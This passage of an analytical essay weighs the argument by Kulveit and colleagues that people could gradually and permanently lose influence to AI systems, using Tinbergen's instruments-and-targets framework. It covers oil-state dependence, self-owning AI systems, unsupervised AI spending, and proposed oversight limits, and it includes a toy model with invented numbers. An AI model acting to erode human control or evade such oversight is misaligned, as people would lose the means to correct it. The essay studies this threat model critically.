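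But the rule doesn't imply that AI systems will pursue aims different from people's. If people can revise the targets, they can delegate without losing control. Kulveit and colleagues accept that each system may do exactly what its operator asks, but they worry that the economy as a whole can still move away from what people want. If every company tells its system to maximise profit, each company can revise its own system's target, but nobody has set a target for employment or the price of food. The public then has no more control over employment or food prices than if the systems had aims of their own.

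People may lose influence even before AI systems act alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while a person still signs every decision. An analyst who classified instruments by signature would miss this change, because every instrument would still be counted in *h*.

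Tinbergen's framework takes every party's targets as given, so it does not cover the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. If AI profits had the same effect, a government's targets would move away from those of its citizens. Its taxes and spending would still belong to *h*, but they would no longer serve most people, so splitting the instruments into human-held and AI-held would understate the loss. The strength of the effect is uncertain, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

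The rule also only partly supports the idea that losses spread from one area to another. Because most instruments affect several targets, a party that gains one instrument usually gains influence over more than one outcome. But the same links can help people, as when Preston's government reached a second target through its effect on the first. Kulveit and colleagues agree that the links favour neither side, but they warn that using one institution to correct another can shift the problem. For example, if a state replaces lost wages with benefits funded by taxes on AI, it protects household incomes but makes households dependent on a state that no longer needs their work.

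Ownership may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. They add that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

The most serious claim is that the loss would be permanent, and counting today's instruments cannot show whether this is true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the condition more precisely: people must lose their influence and permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. A country that could still rewrite its laws or replace its AI systems would not meet the second part, however little influence it had now.

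Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let things go so far. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the danger and none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects AI to provoke political movements and conflict, which could change or reverse the trend. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and propose mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that held back would fall behind economically.

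Both outcomes are possible in a simple model with invented numbers. Let *q* be people's influence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Competition removes 10 per cent of it every year. People react more strongly the more they have lost, but they also need influence to win any back, so each year they regain *ρq*(1 − *q*), where *ρ* is the strength of their reaction. If *ρ* is 0.2, influence settles at 0.5. If *ρ* is 0.08, it falls towards zero, even though people keep resisting.

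We would have to measure both the loss and the reaction to find out which of these is closer to the truth. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how fast instruments are passing to AI systems, but not whose targets the systems pursue.
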